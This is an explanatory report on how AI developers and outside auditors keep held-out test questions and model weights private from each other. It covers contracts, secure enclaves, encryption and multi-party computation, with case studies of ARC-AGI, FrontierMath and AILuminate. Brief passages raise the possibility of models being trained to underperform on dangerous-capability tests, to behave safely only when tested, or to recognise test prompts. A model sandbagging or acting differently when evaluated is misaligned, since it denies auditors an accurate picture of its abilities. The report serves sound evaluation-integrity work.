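# Privacy-preserving cooperation between AI developers and auditors on held-out test queries

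## What developers and auditors need to hide from each other

In an external evaluation, an outside organisation (the auditor) tests an AI model owned by another organisation (the developer). Governments, non-profits and companies run these tests to learn what a model can do and whether it behaves safely. The tests may use held-out queries, which are questions kept out of public view and out of the developer's training data. Many developers keep their models secret and many auditors keep their questions secret, so each has something to hide from the other. Privacy-preserving evaluation lets them complete the test anyway, through arrangements that range from written contracts to cryptography and special hardware.

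Suppose an auditor has 1,000 held-out queries about biology. The auditor sends them to the developer's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send text to the developer's servers and receive text back. The servers have to read each question to answer it, so by the end of the test the developer has received the whole set. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the auditor cannot look inside the servers to check. The private test sets of ARC-AGI and FrontierMath rely on agreements of this kind.

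The auditor could instead ask for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and run the questions on its own machines. This keeps the questions private, but it gives the auditor a working copy of the developer's most valuable asset, which the auditor could misuse or lose to a thief. Few developers agree to this. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. The problem doesn't arise when the developer has already published the weights, because the auditor can download them.

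### How much harm a leaked question does

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. It can raise a model's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure, because the model may have memorised the answers.

*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence by looking for traces of two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, in 31 finished models. It compared how well each model predicted the exact wording of the original problems with how well it predicted paraphrases. A large gap suggests that the original wording was in the model's training data. About half the models showed signs of training on the benchmarks' *training* portions. Developers may legitimately use these portions, but comparisons are unfair if they do not disclose it. There was less evidence of training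 on the *test* portions. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every sampled five-token sequence in 223 GSM8K training problems and 67 MATH training problems, but in only 25 MATH test problems. Later writers sometimes cite this work as proof of widespread test leakage, but it does not establish that.

Testing through an API can also expose test data to the developer. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by testing through channels that did not rule out training on user data. Nobody outside the developer knows how much of this material went into training.

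In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated training data to study the effects. They trained language models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They kept the total amount of training text constant for each model size, so extra copies replaced web text.

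Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test problems solved hardly more of them than clean models, which had been trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores rose to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell to the level of the clean models, because the models had memorised solutions instead of learning mathematics.

A finer measure picked up an effect much sooner. Cross-entropy loss measures how poorly a model predicts a text, here the reference solutions, and lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss to the curve

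L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computing power spent on training, R is the number of test-set copies, and E(R) is the floor that the loss approaches as computing power grows without limit. The estimated floor was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. Even a single copy took almost all the models below the clean floor. If the fitted curve really does extend indefinitely, no amount of clean training could have matched that one copy on this measure.

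These results may not carry over directly to the auditor with 1,000 questions. The models were tiny by current standards and could solve almost no MATH problems they had not seen, so the experiment cannot show how memorisation mixes with real skill. The doses were also large. For the biggest model, 100 copies come to about 2% of all training text. Adding more fresh text diluted the effect, and making the model choose its words more randomly cut the most contaminated models' scores by a factor of up to 40. The leaked text also included full solutions, whereas an API test normally reveals only the questions. One logged test run probably does not ruin a benchmark, but the auditor cannot tell whether there was only one, or whether someone at the developer has since written out the answers and trained on them repeatedly.

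Safety tests raise another concern, because a developer may prefer a *low* score on a test of dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that a developer who knows the tasks could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. Some questions are also hazardous, such as those that contain details useful for a cyberattack.

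### The mutual privacy problem

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the conflict with sets. The model owner M and the evaluator E each have a set of information, I_M and I_E, which can include models, datasets and assurances as well as facts. Each wants to keep part of its set private from the other, and these private subsets are P_M and P_E. R_E is the set of things the evaluator requires from the owner, and R_M is the set the owner requires from the evaluator.

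A privacy problem exists when one party requires something that the other wants to hide, for instance when P_M ∩ R_E is not empty. The problem is *mutual* when each party requires something that the other wants to hide, so neither P_M ∩ R_E nor P_E ∩ R_M is empty.

Besides the weights, a developer may want to hide the model's architecture (its internal design), its training methods and data, the exact version under test, the procedure for generating answers, and the details of its safeguards. Auditors have reasons to want many of the same things. An auditor needs a version without safeguards to find the most harmful thing a model can do, and needs to know what was in the training data to tell whether a correct answer reflects reasoning or memory.

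The auditor wants to hide its questions and methods from the developer, who has no real need to read them. But the developer does need assurance that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits and protecting whatever it has received. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the easiest way to get this assurance is to watch the auditor work, which reveals the questions.

If an auditor must personally inspect the training data and the developer will not show it, no encryption scheme will satisfy both. But often a party needs only an answer that depends on the secret, rather than the secret itself. An auditor who wants to know whether two tests used the same model can use a version number that carries no other information. An auditor who wants a score does not need the weights, provided that a trustworthy person or system computes the score.

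### What can leak

"The test" and "the model" each consist of several parts, and an arrangement may protect one part while exposing another.

| Item | Who wants it hidden | What the other side could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Auditor | Train on them, or recognise the test when it comes |
| Reference answers | Auditor | Train the model to repeat the solutions |
| Grading method | Auditor | Improve the measured number without improving the ability |
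| Model responses | Often both | Infer the question from the answer, or study how the model works |
| Scores | Depends on the agreement | Work out which questions the model failed, if scores are itemised |
| Weights | Developer | Run, copy or alter the model |
| Inference code | Developer | Learn the architecture and answer-generating methods |

Inference code is the software that uses a model's weights to turn a question into a response. Developers need to hide it as well as the weights, because an auditor can learn a good deal about the model's design from the code alone.

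The grading method can be worth hiding even when no test questions leak. Bucknall and colleagues describe a classifier, a program that sorts cases into "yes" and "no". If its developer knows that the auditor will measure only the share of true "yes" cases it catches, the developer can make it answer "yes" more often and accept more false alarms. They also cite Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from steering position, speed and other signals, and changed their behaviour during them.

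Responses can reveal information that each side wants to hide. A developer who sees a detailed answer about a particular toxin can largely infer the question. If the auditor receives the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word, it can compute more precise statistics, but it can also infer details of the model's architecture.

### Secrecy is not enough

Even if the developer never sees the 1,000 questions and the auditor never sees the weights, the score may be worthless, because the developer might have supplied a more cautious model than the one it sells. Trask and colleagues therefore distinguish *privacy*, meaning who can see the data, from *veracity* (also called integrity), meaning whether the computer ran the program it was supposed to run. In an evaluation, veracity means assurance that the agreed model was run on the agreed test.

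For a test result to apply to a product, integrity checks have to extend beyond the test itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers often change a model between the outside test and the public release. It suggests keeping tamper-resistant records of each change, or repeating the evaluation on the public version to check for similar results. Repeating the test through an API exposes the questions again.

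Auditors can also cheat or make mistakes. If an auditor runs an open model on its own machine and publishes a score, the developer has to trust that the auditor ran the test correctly. A secret question set is also hard for anyone else to check for mistakes, which Rajore and colleagues treat as a separate problem that private benchmarks create. Even a flawless test does not prevent selective reporting. Trask and colleagues cite research that found that one developer tried 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best scorer.

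### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a sound modern function. An auditor can therefore commit to its questions by publishing the hash of the question file before the test and showing the file to a referee afterwards. The referee recomputes the hash and can tell whether the auditor swapped any questions. A developer can commit to its weights in the same way. Hashing hides long, unpredictable files well, but if the file contains only "A", "B", "C" or "D", anyone can hash all four and compare the results with the published hash. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing and keep that number secret until the file is revealed.

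**Secure enclaves and attestation.** A secure enclave is a protected computing environment in which the chip encrypts the memory, which is meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading it. The developer could send in its weights and the auditor its questions, and the program inside would release only a score. Before sending anything, both use remote attestation to check which program is running in the enclave. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key that traces back to secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. Each party supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in this signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The party then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program it has approved. Only if everything matches does it hand over its data or the key that decrypts it, a step known as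 key release.

Attestation identifies the software but does not make it safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins, so an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip had signed its report. The trusted computing base is everything the protection depends on, from the chip's firmware to the evaluation program, and a flaw in any part of it can expose the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* regards enclave-based checks as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between rival states.

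**Homomorphic encryption** lets someone calculate with data while it remains encrypted. In a toy version, the auditor encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The auditor encrypts 2 as 8 and 3 as 27 and sends these to the developer. The developer multiplies them to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18, and sends back 18. The auditor decrypts by raising 18 to the seventh power and again taking the remainder, which gives 6, or 2 × 3. This version is easy to break by hand, but real schemes use enormous numbers and added randomness. More powerful schemes support both addition and multiplication, which can be used to build or approximate the calculations in a neural network. The auditor would hold the only decryption key, and the developer would run its model on questions it could not read. This takes far more computing time than running the model on unencrypted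 questions, and the encryption does not by itself prove that the developer used the right model.

In secure multi-party computation, the parties calculate a joint result by exchanging messages that look random. Suppose the auditor has the number 7 and the developer has 5, and they keep only the last two digits of any sum. The auditor splits 7 into 62 and 45, and sends 45 to the developer. The developer splits 5 into 67 and 38, and sends 38 to the auditor. Neither piece reveals anything on its own. The auditor adds 62 and 38 and gets 00, while the developer adds 45 and 67 and gets 12. They add these two results and learn that the total is 12.

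Each party can now subtract its own number from the result to learn the other's. No protocol can prevent this, because a protocol can hide only what the result doesn't reveal. In a model evaluation, the pieces would represent questions and weights. Multiplying them takes many more messages, so the method needs far more communication than an enclave. Rajore and colleagues add that such systems assume every participant knows the model's architecture.

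A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. A friend who can see a difference will always be right, while one who is bluffing has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row. The colour-blind person ends up convinced without learning which ball is which colour. A developer could similarly commit to its weights and prove that they produced a given response. This would assure the auditor of the response's integrity while keeping the weights secret, but the developer would still need the question to run the model and build the proof.

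All these guarantees depend on how the parties behave. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. For example, a semi-honest developer runs the agreed model but saves every message to try to reconstruct a question. A malicious developer also changes the model or sends false messages. Rajore and colleagues note that the most efficient multi-party systems assume semi-honest behaviour, although others don't require this assumption.

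Another danger is collusion, where parties pool what they know or control. Trask and colleagues say enclave protection depends on the belief that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not collude against the user. An auditor has more reason to question that belief when the developer also owns the cloud.

### Whether the auditor is the neglected party

Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing methods mostly protect the developer and leave the auditor exposed. They had a strong case about ordinary practice at the time. Outside testers usually worked through the developer's API, and if a developer offered not to retain their data, they had no clear way to verify that it was not retained. The tests were voluntary, so a developer that disliked an auditor's terms could decline to take part. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and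 Toner, 2025) describes a similar imbalance in projects that used software from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for research on private data. In the deployments up to that point, the model owner could approve or refuse every research question.

Their case against published proposals is weaker. Several of the schemes they review do fit the description. One requires the developer to read and approve all audit code, and two that use zero-knowledge proofs assume that the developer sees the entire audit. But they also discuss a 2024 enclave trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which was designed to hide the test data from the developer and the weights from the auditor. Their main complaint about secrecy in that trial is that it showed the auditor the model's architecture, which is a problem for the developer. Beers and Toner raise the objection one would expect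 on the auditor's behalf, that Anthropic could read the evaluation code.

Bucknall and colleagues also overlook TRUCE, which had already offered ways to protect both sides with enclaves or multi-party computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* later proposed hardware with the same aim. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in 2026 outside evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on private prompts inside an enclave. So the auditor's need for secrecy was neglected in everyday testing and in part of the literature, but some researchers had addressed it.

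There is also a reasonable case for telling the developer more. After an early outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could often help just as well by giving auditors more information about the model, though this would mean repeating some work. For those who want the public to be able to scrutinise auditors, they suggest an accreditation body that approves competent evaluators. That seems sensible, but if the body has to read the secret questions to judge their quality, it could leak them too.

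## Private questions protected by agreement in ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

An auditor that tests a proprietary model through the developer's API accepts the developer's terms or negotiates its own, and grades the responses on its own computers. The developer receives the questions but not the reference answers, and promises not to store the questions or train on them.

### The path of one question

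OpenAI says that since March 2023 it has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. It may still store an auditor's secret question in several places.

The question leaves the auditor's computer encrypted and has to be decrypted on arrival. Cloudflare, an outside network company, decrypts questions sent to the web addresses that OpenAI reserves for processing in the United States and Europe. To monitor its API for misuse, OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default. These may contain the question, the response and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it considers this reasonably necessary to prevent harm.

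The question then reaches the chips that run the model. These may store an encrypted copy of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating them if the same text is sent again. Some services also save the whole exchange, and one major service does so for at least 30 days by default. If the auditor lets the model use outside tools, the companies that run those tools receive whatever the model sends them and handle it under their own rules.

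Approved customers can get *zero data retention*, which keeps their questions and responses out of the misuse logs and stops the main services from saving them, though the 24-hour copy can remain. An auditor can lose this protection by accident, because it does not cover questions uploaded as a file, sent as a batch or run through OpenAI's own evaluation tool. OpenAI keeps those until someone deletes them.

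OpenAI can, with written notice, withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read material that the classifiers flag. Auditors who test for dangerous abilities are especially likely to trigger such classifiers. When the testing company Vals AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the safeguards blocked nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

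Anthropic has similar exceptions for its strongest models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. If the auditor reaches the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored copy stays with that cloud company.

The network company, cloud host, tool providers and human reviewers may each have a copy of the private questions, and there may be copies in the misuse logs and on the model's servers. Zero retention reduces the number of stored copies.

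### ARC-AGI's three levels of secrecy

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The third version uses interactive games.

Anyone can download ARC-AGI's public tasks. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private tasks, but it sends them to commercial APIs to test leading models and accepts that some may leak over time. It reserves the fully private tasks for its competition and gives only a few trusted parties access to them. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the fully private set "theoretically free from leakage". In ARC-AGI-2, the semi-private and fully private sets have 120 tasks each.

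The competition can offer this protection because entrants hand over their code and the organisers run it on the hidden tasks. Entrants have little reason to object, since they must make their solutions open source to win a prize. OpenAI was not going to hand over o3, the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, so the tasks had to go to OpenAI. The semi-private set exists for this kind of test.

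According to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks. The versions of o3 that OpenAI later released scored lower, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 53% for one of them. Even if OpenAI kept none of the private questions, the early scores were a poor guide to the product customers received.

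ARC Prize now requires zero data retention from every developer it tests, and signs confidentiality agreements where applicable. It disables web search, because a model could leak tasks by searching for them, and it tells developers not to expect repeated tests that would help them tune a model. If it suspects a developer has targeted the hidden tasks, it can investigate, remove the scores and bar the developer permanently. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year to replace exposed tasks with new ones.

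In June 2026 these rules conflicted with a new Anthropic rule. To detect attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its strongest models for 30 days, including those from customers who previously had zero retention. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under those terms, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that other evaluators also withheld private questions. ARC Prize's *Results* has since listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, without giving the terms of the test. Anthropic can authorise exceptions, and its *Covered Models* describes a system that can keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The system is due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026.

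ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. In ARC-AGI-1 the public tasks are easier, so a model should score higher on them. If one model scores 80% on the public tasks and 72% on the semi-private ones, and a later model scores 82% and 81%, the narrower gap could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This check stops working as scores approach 100%, because a model with 98.5% on the semi-private tasks can score at most 1.5 points higher on the public ones, even if nothing has leaked. In ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so a leak would widen the gap.

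### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with expert mathematicians. OpenAI paid for most of it and received many of the problems and solutions before any test took place.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. In December, when OpenAI announced o3, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, later explained that OpenAI had run this test itself, using its own copy of the dataset, and that Epoch had not yet verified the result. Romer quotes his comment in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

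The dispute began in January 2025 with *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but that the two organisations had "a verbal agreement" not to use them for training. Another reader urged him to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. Besiroglu also mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see. In *bruce's Shortform*, the forum user bruce pointed out that this set did not exist yet. He also collected a response from OpenAI, which denied training on the data.

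Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the questions and solutions. For 50 of them, which Epoch was still finalising, OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. Its statement did not mention the promise about training.

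The benchmark later grew to 350 problems. Epoch published 12 of them, leaving 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and 48 in Tier 4, the hardest. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch withheld the other 53 solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 questions with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems entirely.

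OpenAI still receives those 20 questions whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model on them. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes one test of GPT-5.2 Pro in which Epoch ran the questions by hand on the ChatGPT website because the API kept timing out.

The split gives Epoch a way to look for cheating. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it held, its models should do better on those problems than on the rest. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch withheld. Epoch found that this difference was not statistically significant. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

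√(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points. The gap would have to reach about 15 points to pass the usual threshold for significance, so this check could easily miss a modest advantage. It also cannot show whether OpenAI made use of the questions alone, since it had all of them.

On Tier 4, by contrast, OpenAI's models did better on the problems OpenAI did not have. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of those problems and 25% of the ones OpenAI had. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems OpenAI did not have and 5 of the 28 it had. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, one would expect the opposite, unless the withheld problems happen to be easier. None of these scores is good evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but the samples are too small to show that it kept the promise.

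Epoch released a revised version of FrontierMath on June 12, 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Many of these errors had persisted for more than a year. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" of the revised benchmark, and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement. The earlier counts cannot be carried over unchanged, because Epoch has removed some of the problems they included.

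### Which leaks a private set prevents

Private question sets guard well against accidental contamination, because a developer that trains on web text will not pick up questions that nobody has posted online. They also keep the questions from developers whose models the auditor has not tested.

This protection has become more attractive to companies that rank models. Artificial Analysis combines several test results into one score, its Intelligence Index. In September 2026, it announced a version that gave more weight to held-out test sets "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version added AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with private questions, and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy for the best models. Artificial Analysis marks the index's private tests in its current methodology. The change does less to stop a tested developer from collecting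 questions on its own servers.

Auditors can leak questions too. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes an earthquake-prediction competition in which a research paper had already included summary statistics and a graph of the hidden test data. A few teams found that research paper and used it to their advantage.

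A developer can also prepare for a test without seeing its hidden questions by training on many similar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a dispute over whether this explains Claude Opus 5's large gain on ARC-AGI-3. Guanghan Ning tested the model on his own private puzzle games, where its gain over its predecessor was much smaller. On a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Scores can also leak information if a developer can test repeatedly and see what changes.

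Sculley and colleagues propose a strict rule that treats a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. They want competitions to provide a steady supply of new tasks instead. All of them work or have worked at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in this solution. Still, the rule is sensible if "leaked" means that the auditor can no longer guarantee secrecy. The score on a leaked test is not necessarily wrong, since a few leaked copies hardly raised scores in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues.

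### When a contract is enough

An agreement costs little and can take effect immediately. It works with a model of any size and needs no special hardware. If the developer breaks a written contract, the auditor can go to court, and a benchmark organiser can also ban the developer and announce why. A verbal promise like the one about FrontierMath is harder to prove, and outsiders cannot read its terms.

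Developers also have their own reasons to comply. Besiroglu argued that AI companies benefit from test sets they know are uncontaminated, because they need to measure their own progress. ARC Prize requires commercial APIs on its main leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with that many paying customers has to build models that work outside the benchmark.

But a penalty deters a breach only if someone is likely to discover it. Score comparisons like those for FrontierMath can miss a real advantage or flag an innocent difference. An access log such as Anthropic's would help, but the company being tested runs it. Probably only an insider or a court case would reveal a careful breach.

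Contracts are therefore a reasonable choice for a public leaderboard that can replace its questions every year. An auditor can limit the damage further by dividing the questions into groups and exposing only some groups at a time. Contracts are a weaker choice for tests of dangerous abilities, where questions may be hazardous or hard to replace and the developer may want a low score.

The table shows what each side received under these arrangements. The FrontierMath counts are for the private problems in the original version.

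| Case | What the developer saw | What the auditor saw | What the auditor withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, semi-private set | Tasks, during the test | Model responses | Reference answers |
| ARC-AGI, fully private set | No tasks | Competition entrants' code | Tasks and answers |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, OpenAI | All 290 questions and 237 solutions, in advance | Model responses | 53 solutions |
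| FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI | 28 questions with solutions, in advance; the other 20 questions during tests | Model responses | 20 solutions |
| FrontierMath, other developers | Questions, during tests | Model responses | Solutions |
| FrontierMath, revised version, OpenAI | "A subset" in advance; other questions during tests | Model responses | Material outside that subset, until tested |
| Artificial Analysis, private tests | Questions, during tests | Model responses | Reference answers or grading material |

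## Dividing private queries into cohorts in AILuminate

A test exposes only the questions it uses, so an auditor that holds some questions back can still test with secret questions later. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds AI benchmarks, does this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. AILuminate tests a model with prompts meant to draw out harmful responses in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and suicide, and measures the percentage of responses that violate its rules.

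### Practice, official and reserve prompts

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe the first full version of the benchmark in *AILUMINATE*. Three suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over the hazards. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a cover story. MLCommons randomly drew two sets of 12,000 prompts from this pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. It also had reserve prompts for replacing official ones later.

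| Set | Prompts | Who may see it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, taken from the practice set | Anyone | Examples and in-house tests |
| Practice | 12,000 | Those who request it from MLCommons | Preparing a model for the official test |
| Official | 12,000 | MLCommons, and developers whose servers receive the prompts during a test | Published grades |
| Reserve | Additional | MLCommons, until it rotates them in | Replacing official prompts and checking for overfitting |

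The suppliers also know the prompts they wrote. MLCommons' contracts forbid them to license the same prompts to anyone else.

Developers can learn a good deal about the official test from the practice set, because MLCommons designed the two to be statistically equivalent. MLCommons discourages developers from training directly on the demo prompts, but it offers the practice set for repeated in-house "alignment" to the benchmark, followed by a trial run with the same private evaluator that grades the official test. This preparation may make a model safer in general, or only better at handling AILuminate's kind of prompt.

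MLCommons runs the official test and does not let developers repeat it on demand. It tests some models through their developers' APIs, which exposes the prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues list this exposure among the ways the benchmark can fail.

### Rotation and retirement

Ghosh and colleagues planned to introduce new prompts periodically and compare each model's results on the new and old ones. A model that does much better on the old prompts may have overfitted, meaning that its developer has tuned it to those prompts without making it safer in general. They did not plan to search the internet for leaked prompts.

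In April 2026 MLCommons announced a more detailed plan, the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System. MLCommons will replace prompts when measurements show they no longer work well, rather than on fixed dates. It will look for prompts that no longer separate safer models from less safe ones, prompts that almost every model handles well, and prompts whose results have become correlated with each other.

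The measurements draw on item response theory, which exam boards use to judge individual questions. In a common version of the theory, a model with safety level θ handles a prompt safely with probability

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates models just above that level from models just below it. If every current model is far above b, they all handle the prompt safely and it no longer helps to rank them.

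MLCommons plans to recalculate the balance of hazards, difficulty and language across the whole set after it adds or retires prompts. If too few hard privacy prompts remain, for example, it will ask contributors to write more. It also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why MLCommons included it. MLCommons was still building the first parts of this system in 2026 and did not report a completed rotation in its April account.

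These rules help manage a benchmark that is becoming less reliable, but they do less to keep its prompts secret. A developer can copy a prompt the first time it arrives, long before the prompt's statistics change. MLCommons also arranges for developers to let its prompts through, because thousands of harmful-looking requests would otherwise set off their abuse detectors. This could help a developer recognise the test and give more cautious responses. A sealed environment could keep the prompts from the developer, and in August Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of one with MLCommons and others.

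### The longevity score

MLCommons supports its claims for AILuminate with a longevity score of 75 out of 100, compared with a median of 5 for 26 benchmarks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, the benchmark rating system that produced these scores. Longevity, one of BenchRisk's five measures, covers problems that make a benchmark less reliable over time, such as leaked questions.

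BenchRisk lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. Each problem f has a severity s_f between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. Each precaution m that the benchmark has adopted reduces the likelihood by a fraction l_m, the severity by a fraction q_m, or both. The benchmark earns points for the risk it removes:

score = Σ_f s_f × [1 − Π_m (1 − l_m)(1 − q_m)].

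BenchRisk adds up the points for all the longevity problems and rescales the total so that a score of 100 means the benchmark has removed all the known risk.

One of these problems, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. AILuminate does not allow tests on demand, which BenchRisk estimates reduces the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate scores 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of language understanding, has no such restriction and scores 0 points.

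The private version of ARC-AGI had the second-highest longevity score, 52, and the benchmarks ranked below it all scored 28 or less. McGregor and colleagues rounded the published scores to whole numbers, and the median of those rounded scores is 5.5.

The severities and reductions are expert judgements. Normally, two reviewers read each benchmark's public documents and agreed on which precautions it had taken. When five members of the team scored one benchmark separately, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.53 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

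MLCommons overstates the case when it calls BenchRisk independent. Six of BenchRisk's eleven authors also co-authored AILuminate. BenchRisk grew out of MLCommons working groups, and the first two benchmarks it scored were AILuminate and its predecessor. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour early benchmarks, but also describe an effect in the other direction. For three benchmarks, apparently including AILuminate, the benchmark's own authors entered the scores, which the BenchRisk team then confirmed.

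AILuminate's lead over most of the other benchmarks is still believable, because many of them publish their questions. But its score of 75 rates precautions and does not measure how long any prompt has stayed secret. McGregor and colleagues tried to check whether models take longer to master benchmarks with higher longevity scores, but only seven benchmarks had suitable data, and they considered that far too few.

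### One key for each cohort

AILuminate treats its official set of 12,000 prompts as a single cohort. An auditor could instead divide its private prompts into several cohorts, encrypt each one under a different key, and open one cohort per test. The steps below are a general design that uses standard tools and do not come from a single published protocol.

1. The auditor divides the prompts at random within each topic, much like dealing out a separate pack of cards for each topic. Each cohort then has the same mix of topics. The developer learns nothing about the prompts, except for any topics and totals the auditor announces.

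2. The auditor encrypts each cohort under its own random key. It gives the developer the encrypted files and a hash of each file and each key. The developer learns roughly how much text each file contains, and can check later that the auditor has not swapped any prompts. The hash of the key matters because, with some common encryption methods, a dishonest auditor could prepare a file that opens to different texts under different keys.

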